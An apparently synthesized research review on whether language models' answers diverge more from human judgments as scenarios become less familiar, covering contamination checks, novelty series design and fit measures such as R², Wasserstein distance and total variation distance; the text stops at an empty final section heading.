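# Do language models depart further from human reasoning as scenarios become less familiar?

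## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Most people who plan to wash a stack of dirty dishes think of soap, water and a sponge. Without those or a dishwasher, they have to consider what else in the house would get food off a plate. Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Structured, flexible, and robust*, gave both versions of the task to people and to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. For the harder version, one person proposed wipes and paper towels, and another proposed sterilizing the dishes with tongs and the heat of a stove. One of GPT-3's plans was to wipe the dishes with a paper towel and then hold the towel in place with a rubber band.

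A language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often compare language models' answers to questions about plans, causes and other people's intentions with the answers people give. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with short stories about sporting events in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. They also tested a second system, in which a language model writes a small program for each story and the program computes the answer. This system matched people's answers better overall than language models alone did, and its lead was largest on the stories to which other participants had added unexpected details. Wong and colleagues suggested that language models "may face particular challenges" in fitting human judgments as scenarios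 become less familiar, and they cited the study with the dishes as a parallel.

This suggestion is tentative because it is based on a single underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B. Wong and colleagues listed a comparison with stronger models as future work.

### Why familiarity might matter

One reason to expect such a pattern is the way language models are trained. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that we can predict where a model will fail by considering the problem it was trained to solve. A standard language model is trained to predict the next word in Internet text. Its *training distribution* is the range of material it learned from and how often each kind appeared. A simple cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, shows that frequency matters as well as range. Shifting by 12 places is no harder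 than shifting by 13, but the 13-place version is over 100 times more common in Internet text. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a 13-place message perfectly, but when given the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it returned a fluent and entirely different one. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the calculation for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

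A model can often handle a familiar request by reproducing a pattern that occurs many times in its training text. Sentences about washing dishes, for example, usually go on to mention soap. Without soap, a good answer depends on which objects remain, what each does to a greasy plate, and how one step affects the next. Cognitive scientists call an internal representation of such a situation a mental model. Its parts correspond to parts of the situation, so changing one part has consequences for the rest. Wong and colleagues hold that people build small mental models on the spot when they meet something new. If people do this while language models rely on recall, their answers should match when both methods lead to the same answer and differ when they don't.

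That argument needs a premise about people and a premise about models, and there are grounds to doubt both.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday cause-and-effect questions to 142 people and 46 language models. Details that should have made no difference changed people's answers, and the models' answers tended to change in similar ways. The researchers then switched off some of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. When they switched off the heads that responded most to the particular objects in a question, the models' answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to the abstract relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. They conclude that people, too, rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. If that is right, people and models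 might make similar mistakes in unfamiliar scenarios, and the gap between them need not grow. But the questions were about things like glasses, tables and stoves, so the study provides little evidence about how people reason when they have no familiar pattern to use, and its evidence about mechanism comes only from the models.

The premise about models has become less secure since 2023, because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This intermediate reasoning is called a *chain of thought*. The model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so it can build on them. A *reasoning model* is a language model whose developers have trained it to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested it on some of their earlier tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).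 It did about equally well on common and rare versions of several tasks that had caused problems for earlier models. On ciphers, however, its accuracy still ranged from 92% when the decoded message was a highly probable sentence down to 47% when it was a highly improbable one. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested GPT-5 on small programs, some in a standard notation and others in a notation that ran against normal expectations. GPT-5 wrote more reasoning for the unusual notation but was still less accurate, and allowing it to write more did not close the gap.

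### What counts as unfamiliar

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the material a model learned from and the cases it is tested on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it formally as p_train ≠ p_test, where p_train and p_test are the probability distributions of the training examples and the test cases. One kind is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. A request to wash dishes without soap is an example, because the request is unusual but the facts about grease haven't changed. Another kind is concept shift, in which the correct answer to the same input changes, as when a word changes its meaning. The claim about familiarity mostly concerns covariate shift.

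The definition is hard to apply to the largest models because hardly anyone outside the companies that build them knows what they were trained on, and there is so much training text that almost any topic may appear in it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem at first by testing a small model trained only on simple machine-written stories. These stories should contain no misspellings, so typing errors should be new to the model. With a commercial model, researchers can usually claim only that one scenario is probably rarer than another in the training data. A scenario that is unfamiliar to people may also be familiar to a model. For example, thousands of web pages may describe a sport that few participants have ever watched.

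### A gap that grows

Three statements about novelty sound much alike:

- Language models do worse on novel cases.
- Language models differ from people on novel cases.
- The difference between language models and people grows as cases become more novel.

Wong and colleagues suggest that language models depart further from human reasoning as scenarios become less familiar. Showing that models score poorly on novel scenarios, or that they differ from people, is not enough to establish this.

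Poor scores on unfamiliar material don't show that models depart further from human reasoning, because people may do worse on it too. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can pick the grammatical sentence out of a pair as the words in it become rarer. The models' accuracy fell on some kinds of sentence. Three native English speakers then judged 720 of the pairs, and their accuracy fell on those same kinds and held steady where the models' did. When only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended were counted, the models' drop from common words to the rarest shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 4.2, so part of the drop came from the sentences themselves. The human and model scores come from different sets of responses, so comparing their levels can't show whether models or people lost more accuracy.

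A difference between models and people is also not enough to support the claim, because it may be just as large in familiar scenarios. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others in a task where the learner chooses what to work on. A difference in that task doesn't show whether a less familiar task would produce a larger one.

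To show a *widening gap*, a researcher needs answers from both people and models at two or more levels of novelty. Let D(n) be the distance between the models' answers and people's answers at novelty level n. The claim is that D(n) rises with n. Suppose people solve 90% of the ordinary problems and 70% of the strange ones, while a model solves 80% and 60%. The model does worse on the strange problems and trails people on both kinds, but the gap in accuracy is 10 points at both levels. If the model had solved only 50% of the strange problems, the gap would have doubled to 20 points. People may also disagree more among themselves about strange cases, which makes any single set of answers, a model's or a person's, match the rest less closely. A rise in D(n) therefore counts against the models only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in disagreement among people.

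### Being right and judging as people do

The claim is about *fit to human judgments*, which means how closely a model's answers match those people give to the same questions, whether or not the answers are correct. Suppose a person and a model each get seven of ten two-option questions right. Their scores are identical, but if they have no wrong answers in common, they disagree on six of the ten questions.

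Two of Studdiford and Lupyan's questions illustrate the distinction. In the first, coffee is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it is not on the stove, and 79% of people say so. The second question replaces the coffee with stew. The correct answer is still "colder", but fewer than 1% of people give it.

| | Agrees with most people | Disagrees with most people |
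|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The coffee gets colder | The stew gets colder |
| **Incorrect** | The stew gets warmer | The coffee gets warmer |

A model that answers "colder" both times has a perfect score but fits human answers poorly. If it always answers "colder" about the coffee, its fit is imperfect even there, because about a fifth of people give a different answer.

Some models are more accurate than others but match people's answers less closely. In Studdiford and Lupyan's main set of questions, people were right 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, but these two models matched people less well than weaker ones did. The best match came from a small model, gemma-4-12b, which scored 61%. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to assess new board games. From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's models came closer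 to both the mathematically best assessment and people's. GPT-5 came closer still to the best assessment but moved away from people's.

Models' errors can also resemble human errors. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 383 new logic problems built around fallacies that a psychological theory predicts people will commit. In a typical example, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, but 60% of people in an earlier experiment said it did. Models that ranked higher with users were not correct more often on the new problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the predicted fallacies (a rank correlation of 0.36). This is only indirect evidence that the models'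 errors match human ones, because the study compared them with the theory's predictions rather than with new answers from people.

The gap could widen in two ways. Models may reason worse in unfamiliar scenarios while people do not, as the argument about mental models predicts, or people may make mistakes in unfamiliar scenarios while models stay right. Fit alone does not distinguish these cases, so a study needs to report accuracy as well when its questions have correct answers. The two studies behind the claim used different measures. Collins and colleagues had human raters score how good each plan or explanation was, which is closer to accuracy, and Wong and colleagues measured fit.

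### Where a widening gap would do harm

Social scientists have begun to use language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure in which researchers check a model against existing human results and then trust it in a related setting without human data. A constant gap between model and human responses might be tolerable, because researchers could measure it on the known results and allow for it. If the gap widened as settings became less familiar, the check would be misleading, because the errors would be largest in the new settings where the model was meant to replace people. Hullman and colleagues add that a model may match the known results partly because they were in its training text. They cite a review by Anthis and colleagues (2025) of 53 studies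 that compared models with human subjects, only one of which did so on novel scenarios.

Real users routinely send language models unfamiliar requests. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted a million real requests to OpenAI's models by date, type of user and location. They then trained small models on requests from one group and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models trained on requests from the same setting as the test requests. Another language model judged which response was better, so the figure measures quality rather than fit to human judgments, and much larger models may cope better. The result does show how much requests can differ from one month or city to another.

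People who delegate work to a model also carry over expectations from working with each other. Someone who has seen a colleague handle ordinary cases sensibly can usually guess what that colleague would do in an unusual one, and so leaves many instructions out. When a case arises that nobody foresaw, the model has no specific instruction for it, and the result depends on whether it does roughly what the person would have done. If agreement between models and people declines as cases become less familiar, good agreement on everyday cases is a poor guide to agreement on unforeseen ones.

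## Choosing scenarios that become steadily less familiar

Testing whether the gap between models and people widens requires a *novelty series*, a set of scenarios ordered from familiar to unfamiliar, with everything else held as constant as possible. Holding everything else constant is hard because most changes that make a scenario stranger also make it longer, vaguer or more difficult. Any of those changes could make a model's answers differ more from people's, even if novelty had no effect.

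### Ways to make a scenario less familiar

One way to make scenarios steadily less familiar is to forbid more of the common answers at each level, as Collins and colleagues did with the dirty dishes. The goal stays the same throughout, which rules out the objection that the researchers picked odder goals for later levels. They also don't have to guess which answers are common, because they can take them from earlier participants' responses. But soap is a good solution as well as a familiar one, so forbidding it also makes the task harder. And because the list of forbidden items grows, a model that mentions soap anyway may have lost track of the list rather than misunderstood how to clean dishes.

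Researchers can also remove background details. In one version of the sports stories, Wong and colleagues explained how strength and effort combine to decide a match. In another, they named the two factors and left readers to work out the rest. The matches and results stayed the same, so the versions are easy to compare. The shorter version is probably no less familiar, since people already know that strong rowers tend to row faster. But it is vaguer, and people who fill in the missing details differently will agree less with one another.

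For a later experiment, Wong and colleagues asked participants to invent extra events. This guards against researchers' tendency to think of surprises their own theory can handle, but it gives researchers less control over how unfamiliar the events are. One participant contributed an energy drink and another a pulled muscle, which is very common in sport. The combination of a pulled muscle with a particular pattern of wins and losses may be new, but researchers would need to check this.

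Changing a rule while keeping the form of the task, as with the 12-place and 13-place ciphers, gives much tighter control because the steps stay the same. The drawback is that the familiar answer is now wrong, so both models and people have to avoid giving it as well as work out the new one. A failure could come from either.

An invented game has no old answer for a model to repeat by mistake. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that such a game should have new underlying rules, objects or goals, not just a new layout or a changed number. Ordinary people must also be able to learn it, or researchers will have no human results to compare with the model's. They add that games become less novel as people and models gain experience, so researchers need a way to keep producing new ones. It is also hard to arrange invented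 games in order of familiarity, because nobody has played any of them.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, used scenarios that fall in between. Their 121 board games vary the board, the number of moves in a turn and the conditions for winning, but a move always consists of placing a piece in an empty cell, so people can understand a game from a short description. Some of the changes, such as a bigger board, are shallow by Ying and colleagues' standard because they hardly create a new structure. A rule under which three in a row *loses* comes closer to creating one.

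Finally, researchers can use material published after a model's training data ends, which takes little effort and produces realistic scenarios. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt, cites Li and Flanigan's (2024) finding that models do surprisingly well on datasets released before their training data was created, which is a reason to pay attention to dates. However, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), which gives advice on using models to rate words, points out that outsiders may not be able to verify a company's stated cutoff date. Dates also don't rank scenarios by novelty, since a report on yesterday's football match is new to the model but closely resembles thousands of older ones.

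### Measuring how unfamiliar a scenario is

Whichever method researchers use, they need evidence that the levels are in the right order. The simplest way to get it is to ask people. Collins and colleagues had participants rate on a seven-point scale how typical each goal or event was. The goals ranged from cleaning dishes to removing plaque from a lion's teeth. GPT-3 was more sensitive than people to how typical a goal was, but the researchers found no such difference for explanations. One possible reason is that participants rated the event that started the story rather than the strange part of it. In a prompt about rocks hitting a window that doesn't break, for example, the strange part is the unbroken window. Ratings also don't directly measure what is familiar to a model.

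A researcher can instead count how many features differ from a well-known case. In their study of how language models evaluate games, Collins and colleagues counted differences from tic-tac-toe. A game with a larger board that requires four in a row and accepts only diagonals scores three. Anyone can repeat the count, but it treats all changes as equal. Gomoku, a classic game of getting five in a row on a large board, scores two. Tic-tac-toe with the winning rule reversed scores only one, though far fewer people have played it. The count also failed to predict how much models wrote when reasoning about a game. The models may not adjust their effort to novelty, or the count may not capture what is novel to them.

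Frequency in training text is a closer measure of the familiarity that the claim is about. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) took its frequencies from Dolma, the published training data for the OLMo models. It also explored whether the same counts could stand in for the unpublished data behind Llama and Qwen models. Counting works well for a name or a fixed phrase but less well for a scenario, because somebody has to decide what to count. The words "sofa" and "roof" are common, but plans for getting a sofa onto a roof are rare, and almost any thirty-word sentence is unique.

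The probability a model assigns to a text avoids that decision. A language model gives a probability to each successive word, or piece of a word, so researchers can compute the average surprise over a text of T pieces:

S = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the piece at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given everything before it. A higher S means a less expected text. The measure covers whole scenarios and is specific to the model under test, but it can be computed only if the developer makes the probabilities available. Its weakness is that it mixes wording with content, so a clumsy sentence about washing dishes can score as more surprising than a fluent one about a lion's teeth. Dividing by T also dilutes the effect of a single very strange event in a long, ordinary story.

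Models can sometimes produce improbable text correctly. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to several models without showing any examples. They designed the rules so that correct output would go against the usual patterns of text. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, though performance varied a good deal. Researchers who order scenarios by surprise should also specify whether the question or the answer is surprising, since o1's trouble with ciphers depended on how surprising the answer was.

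### Searching training data for near matches

Some developers publish their training data, so researchers can search it for a scenario instead of estimating how rare the scenario is. Earlier search tools such as *Infini-gram mini* (2025) find only exact matches, so they miss a scenario that is worded slightly differently.

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built a search that accepts similar words, insertions and deletions as well as exact matches. It covers 1.4 trillion *tokens*, the words and fragments that models process, and usually takes less than 0.3 seconds. They searched for every run of ten tokens in a test question and flagged the question if at least 80% of the runs had a close match. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven standard tests. Allowing close matches added 36, and manual inspection confirmed 29 of them. Eighteen were slight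 rewordings, some differing only by an extra comma, and the other eleven were the same problem with different numbers. One test question, for example, gives the sum and difference of two numbers and asks for the larger. The training text contained the same question about another pair, followed by the solution.

The search still works word by word, so it can't connect "U.S." with "United States", let alone recognize a story retold from scratch. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for matches in content, counting a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. Their program converted texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, selected the closest pairs, and passed a sample to a language model to judge. In the training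 data for the model Olmo 3, they found duplicates of every problem in one programming test and of 76% in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

Even in this search, finding no match is weak evidence that a scenario is new. The search covered all of the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage. The researchers also checked the judge by hand and found that, on one test, it had missed 30% of the pairs in which the training example covered part of the test problem or a more general version of it.

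Their training experiments matter even more for anyone designing a series of increasingly unfamiliar scenarios. They trained three models on data that included duplicates of half the problems in a set of reasoning stories, at roughly the rate they estimated for real training data, and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than in models trained without the duplicates, although part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model got worse. In a separate experiment, adding texts that resembled the stories but didn't duplicate any problem made almost no difference. It seems that a model can become familiar with a type of problem without having seen the particular one, but not just from text on the same topic.

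Wong and colleagues based the canoe races in their sports stories on the same causal structure as tug-of-war problems that earlier researchers had published widely. They reasoned that the canoe versions could not have been in the training data. That is true of the wording, but a published tug-of-war problem might count as a duplicate by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, because it shares a logical structure with the canoe version.

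*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, suggests that a minor variation on a known task may reasonably count as contamination. It also notes that earlier exposure strongly affects people's performance too. No sharp line separates a leaked item from a very familiar one, so it is better to report how close a scenario is to its nearest match than to call it "unseen".

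### Errors that can look like a widening gap

The most common problem is that scenarios become longer or more difficult as they become less familiar. Suppose a model's answers are 5 points from people's on short, ordinary stories and 16 points away on long, strange ones. This comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from novelty and how much from length. Testing the two missing combinations would separate the effects. If the gap is 15 points on long, ordinary stories and 6 on short, strange ones, length adds 10 points and novelty adds one.

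Difficulty is harder to separate from novelty than length is. People may do badly on a scenario because it is unfamiliar, so matching scenarios by how often people get them right could remove part of the effect under study. It is safer to match them by the work they require, such as the number of steps, people to keep track of, and moves to look ahead. Making the strangest scenarios so hard that people guess can also hide a real effect, because their answers then contain no pattern to compare with a model's.

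Another error is to assume that a scenario new to people is also new to the model. In Wong and colleagues' study, biathlon was probably new only to the participants. Conversely, participants may have followed recent news that is missing from the model's training text. A warning sign is that people rate a scenario as strange even though it is common in training text, or the reverse. In either case, a difference in answers may only reflect a difference in knowledge.

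Leaked items distort the comparison most when they are at the familiar end of a series, because they raise the model's scores there and make the later levels look worse. One sign of leakage is a drop in accuracy when the wording changes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found such drops on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and they were sharpest in the subjects with the most leaked material. However, rewording detects only word-for-word memorization. Another sign is that the model can recite the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that current models could recall the items of widely used psychological questionnaires and how they are scored.

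Leaks may matter less when measuring how closely models match human judgments. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected published psychology experiments and asked models to name the paper each came from. The best model at this, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact title for 29 of 175. When its guess was closer to the right title, its answers to the experiment were not significantly closer to people's (r = 0.108, p = 0.184). This is not conclusive, since a model could have learned a study's results without being able to name the paper.

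Researchers sometimes use different items at each level of familiarity, though this is the easiest mistake to avoid. Wong and colleagues used 18 stories about three sports in their first two experiments. Their experiment with invented events used nine stories about two sports, with slightly different patterns of wins and losses. Such changes can matter, since Wu and colleagues found large differences in fit even between experiments from the same paper. If dropping one or two items from a level changes the results a lot, the items may be responsible for the trend.

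### One scenario at four levels

Each version of a short story about blame begins with one of the sentences below, followed by this text: "Ana leaves the first opening open every day. Today Ben left the other one open, and the animal got out. How responsible is Ben, from 0 to 100?"

| Level | What has changed | First sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Ana's dog can get out of the house only if the front door and the garden gate are both open. |
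| 2 | Animal | Ana's otter can get out of the house only if the front door and the garden gate are both open. |
| 3 | Animal and building | Ana's otter can get out of the lighthouse only if the front door and the garden gate are both open. |
| 4 | Animal, building and openings | Ana's otter can get out of the lighthouse only if the coal chute and the signal hatch are both open. |

1. *Does anything change besides familiarity?* The versions have the same number of words and the same question. But people may think it more careless to leave a signal hatch open than a garden gate. A separate group should rate how careless each act is, and the researcher should replace any that differ.
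2. *Is the reasoning equally difficult?* Ask people and models whether the animal would have got out if Ben had closed his side. The answer is no at every level. If more of them get this wrong at level 4, the story has become harder to follow.
3. *Is the order right for both people and models?* Collect typicality ratings and search an open training corpus. Escaped dogs should turn up constantly and otters in lighthouses hardly ever. If either measure can't separate levels 3 and 4, merge them.
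4. *Could the model know the problem already?* The wording is new, but researchers often ask who is to blame when two people contribute to a bad outcome. The series therefore tests unfamiliar content within a structure that is probably familiar at all four levels.
5. *Do the levels contain the same items?* A single story could give a misleading result because of some quirk. Write twenty, each in all four versions, and show each participant only one version of any story. Then compare the versions of each story with one another before averaging.

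## Collecting judgments and scoring the fit

Once the stories about Ana and Ben are written, a researcher has to ask people and models how responsible Ben is, then turn the answers into a measure of fit. Mistakes at either step can make the gap between people and models seem to widen when it doesn't, or hide the widening when it does.

### Asking people and models the same question

Many tests of "human-like" AI use labels chosen by the designers rather than answers collected from people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine tests of common sense and social understanding. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. One test labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out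 of 100 on average. A model that had learned the official answer would match human judgments poorly on that question.

People and models also need the same instructions. Earlier researchers had concluded that language models handle sentences with clauses nested inside one another less reliably than people do. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that only the people had received instructions and training. Lampinen then gave large models a simple prompt with a few examples, which contained much less than the human training, and found that they may be as reliable as people. Practice probably helps most when a task is unfamiliar, so this kind of mismatch could by itself widen the gap between models and people as scenarios become less familiar. Wong and colleagues gave their models the participants' full instructions, with the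 video tutorial described in words.

A single answer per person often doesn't show how certain that person is. If half the participants say that Ben bears no responsibility and half say that he bears all of it, each may be certain, or each may have been torn and picked a side. For example, a well-known photograph of a dress divides viewers over its colors, though each viewer tends to be sure. Ying and colleagues therefore asked participants to give a rating on a slider and then rate their confidence separately. People often reported high confidence in a rating near the middle, which suggests that they meant "somewhat" rather than "I don't know". Wong and colleagues instead had each participant click five times on the scale for every question.

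### Getting a range of answers from a model

The closest equivalent to asking many people is asking a model the same question many times, starting afresh each time. Some researchers instead ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on tasks such as deciding whether a post is hate speech. The stated percentages were closer to the real split among people in more than 90% of matched comparisons. Repeated sampling better identified the majority's answer, but the researchers had asked for the most likely human answer each time, which encourages a model to leave out the minority.

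Stated percentages are also predictions of people's judgments rather than the model's own judgments. A model might correctly predict that 30% of people will blame Ben without judging the case as any of them does. To find out whether models judge as people do, it is better to ask them the question that people saw and collect repeated answers.

Repeated answers are only useful if they can vary, and how much they vary depends partly on a setting called *temperature*. Before choosing the next piece of text, a model computes a score zᵢ for each candidate i and converts the scores into probabilities:

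pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature T of 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Lower temperatures concentrate them on the top candidate, and higher ones spread them out. But when the model is nearly certain, a higher temperature makes little difference. If one of two answers has a probability of 99% at T = 1, it still has 91% at T = 2.

Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, found this in practice. They asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5, given that "even" or "only" that person can do something, such as bake a cake. They ran every prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, and the model gave each sentence with "only" a 5 every time. On a subset of the sentences, its answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour conclude that differences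 between runs are noise around a single judgment, whereas differences between people reflect different interpretations. Repeated runs of one model are therefore more like repeated answers from one person than like answers from many people.

Other studies found more benefit from raising the temperature, but also drawbacks. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) simulated business experiments and reported that model answers clustered on a few options in one of them, and that higher temperatures brought the distribution closer to the human one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found better agreement with human populations at higher temperatures, but many more unusable answers. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that models' word associations varied less than those of 100 people at every temperature tested, and that favoring less probable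 responses made the associations less typical of people.

Wong and colleagues used a temperature of 1 because the answers varied too little at lower settings. Whatever the temperature, it should stay the same throughout a novelty series, and researchers should report how many answers were unusable at each level of novelty. If stranger scenarios produce more gibberish, discarding it leaves a more heavily selected set of answers for those scenarios.

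Asking for a chain of thought can also improve or worsen the fit. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of human data, from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and scored how well models predicted the split of people's answers. A chain of thought moved GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3's from 32.9 to 33.2. Ni and colleagues found that it helped ordinary chat models predict disagreement, but that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than chat models on the cases that divided people most. Neither study varied novelty, so finding out whether a chain of thought matters more in strange scenarios requires testing models with and without it at every level of novelty.

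### Comparing averages and distributions

The simplest comparison uses averages. Let hᵢ be people's average rating on question i, let mᵢ be the model's, and let h̄ and m̄ be the averages over all questions. R² is the square of the correlation between the two sets of ratings:

R² = [Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄)]² / [Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

R² equals 1 when the averages lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. A high R² usually means that the model's ratings rise and fall with people's. But a model that rates everyone 20 points too harshly can still have an R² of 1. So can a model that gets the order exactly backwards, because squaring removes the minus sign. Checking the sign of the correlation and the average error can help detect these problems.

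Averages also conceal disagreement. If half of the participants give Ben 0 and half give him 100, a model that always answers 50 matches their average perfectly, although nobody gave that answer. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the full distributions. Suppose ratings of Ben fall into four buckets as follows:

| Rating | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Difference in running totals |
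|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 26–50 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 51–75 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 76–100 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. When the buckets are in order, it is the sum of the differences in the last column:

W = Σₖ |Fₖ − Gₖ|

Fₖ and Gₖ are the running totals for people and the model up to bucket k. Here W = 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.3 buckets, or about 33 points on the original scale. We can check this by moving people's answers to match the model's. Moving 0.4 of them from the first bucket to the last contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and moving 0.1 from the second to the third adds another 0.1.

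*Total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to change, however far they move:

TVD = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The values pₖ and qₖ are the shares of people's and the model's answers in bucket k. For the table, the total variation distance (TVD) is ½ (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5. A second model with shares of 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 would also have a TVD of 0.5 from people, but its Wasserstein distance would be only 0.5 buckets, because its errors are all one bucket away. The Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for ratings, since an answer of 30 is closer to 20 than an answer of 90 is. TVD is the right choice when the options have no order, such as which of four characters to blame.

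Both distances can fall for a misleading reason. A model that knows nothing and spreads its answers evenly over four buckets is 0.75 away from people, in total variation distance, when they all choose the first bucket. It is only 0.3 away from the people in the table, because they disagree more. If people disagree more about stranger stories, such a model will seem to improve. Hu and colleagues deal with this by comparing each model with an even spread U:

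S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

P is the distribution of people's answers and Q is the model's. A perfect match scores 100, and a model as far from people's answers as an even spread scores 0. The model in the table scores 100 × (1 − 0.5/0.3) = −67, so an even spread would have matched people's answers better. The formula is undefined when people are evenly split, because the denominator is zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the average for the whole dataset.

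### How well people predict each other

Because people disagree with one another, researchers compare a model's fit with a *human agreement ceiling*. They estimate this ceiling by splitting participants at random into two halves and measuring how well one half predicts the other. Wong and colleagues repeated the split 1,000 times and scored each one with the same measures they used for the models.

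Measuring a model's score against the ceiling can change how a result looks. Suppose a model's R² with people falls from 0.72 on familiar stories to 0.40 on unfamiliar ones, while the ceiling, the R² between halves of the participants, falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The model has gone from 0.72/0.80 = 90% of the ceiling to 0.40/0.50 = 80%, a much smaller drop than in the raw scores.

A model can, however, score above this ceiling. Each half's average contains random error, while a model's average over many samples may contain very little. Researchers also usually compare the model with all the participants, whose average is steadier than either half's. Let r be the correlation between the two halves, the square root of their R². If people's errors are independent, a model that perfectly predicted the underlying average would have an R² of 2r/(1 + r) with the whole group, which is 0.94 for the familiar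 stories and 0.83 for the unfamiliar ones. The model in the example falls from 76% to 48% of these higher limits. A study should therefore state whether it compares a model with another group of people or with the best possible prediction, because here the first comparison shows a small decline and the second a large one.

### Testing whether the gap widens

A common mistake is to test the difference between people and models separately at each level. If it is statistically significant for strange stories but not for ordinary ones, the gap may still be almost the same size in both. The claim requires a test of the change itself, which statisticians call an *interaction* between source (person or model) and novelty:

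y = β₀ + β₁ × novelty + β₂ × source + β₃ × (novelty × source) + participant effect + story effect

Here y is the score, novelty is 0 for a familiar story and 1 for an unfamiliar one, and source is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. β₁ is the change in people's scores from familiar to unfamiliar stories, β₂ is the gap between models and people on familiar stories, and β₃ is the change in that gap on unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example, where the accuracy gap grew from 10 to 20 percentage points, β₂ and β₃ are both −10. The last two terms account for harsh raters and for stories that get unusual ratings. Equations with such terms are called mixed-effects models, and Collins and colleagues used them in their 2022 study.

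Brousse and Radpour's study of "even" and "only" shows how this works with real data, although it varies the word instead of novelty. People's ratings differed by 2.20 points between the two words and Llama 3.3 70B's by 3.58, so the interaction was 1.38. The Llama figure is based on 4,800 answers. More runs would have made that figure more precise, but only testing other models could show whether the result holds for language models in general.

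To test fit, y should be the distance from people's answers to the same story. For the model, this is its distance from one group of participants, and for people, it is a second group's distance from the first. If y were the rating of Ben, β₃ could be zero even if the model blamed him far too much in half of the strange stories and far too little in the other half.

### Floor effects and small samples

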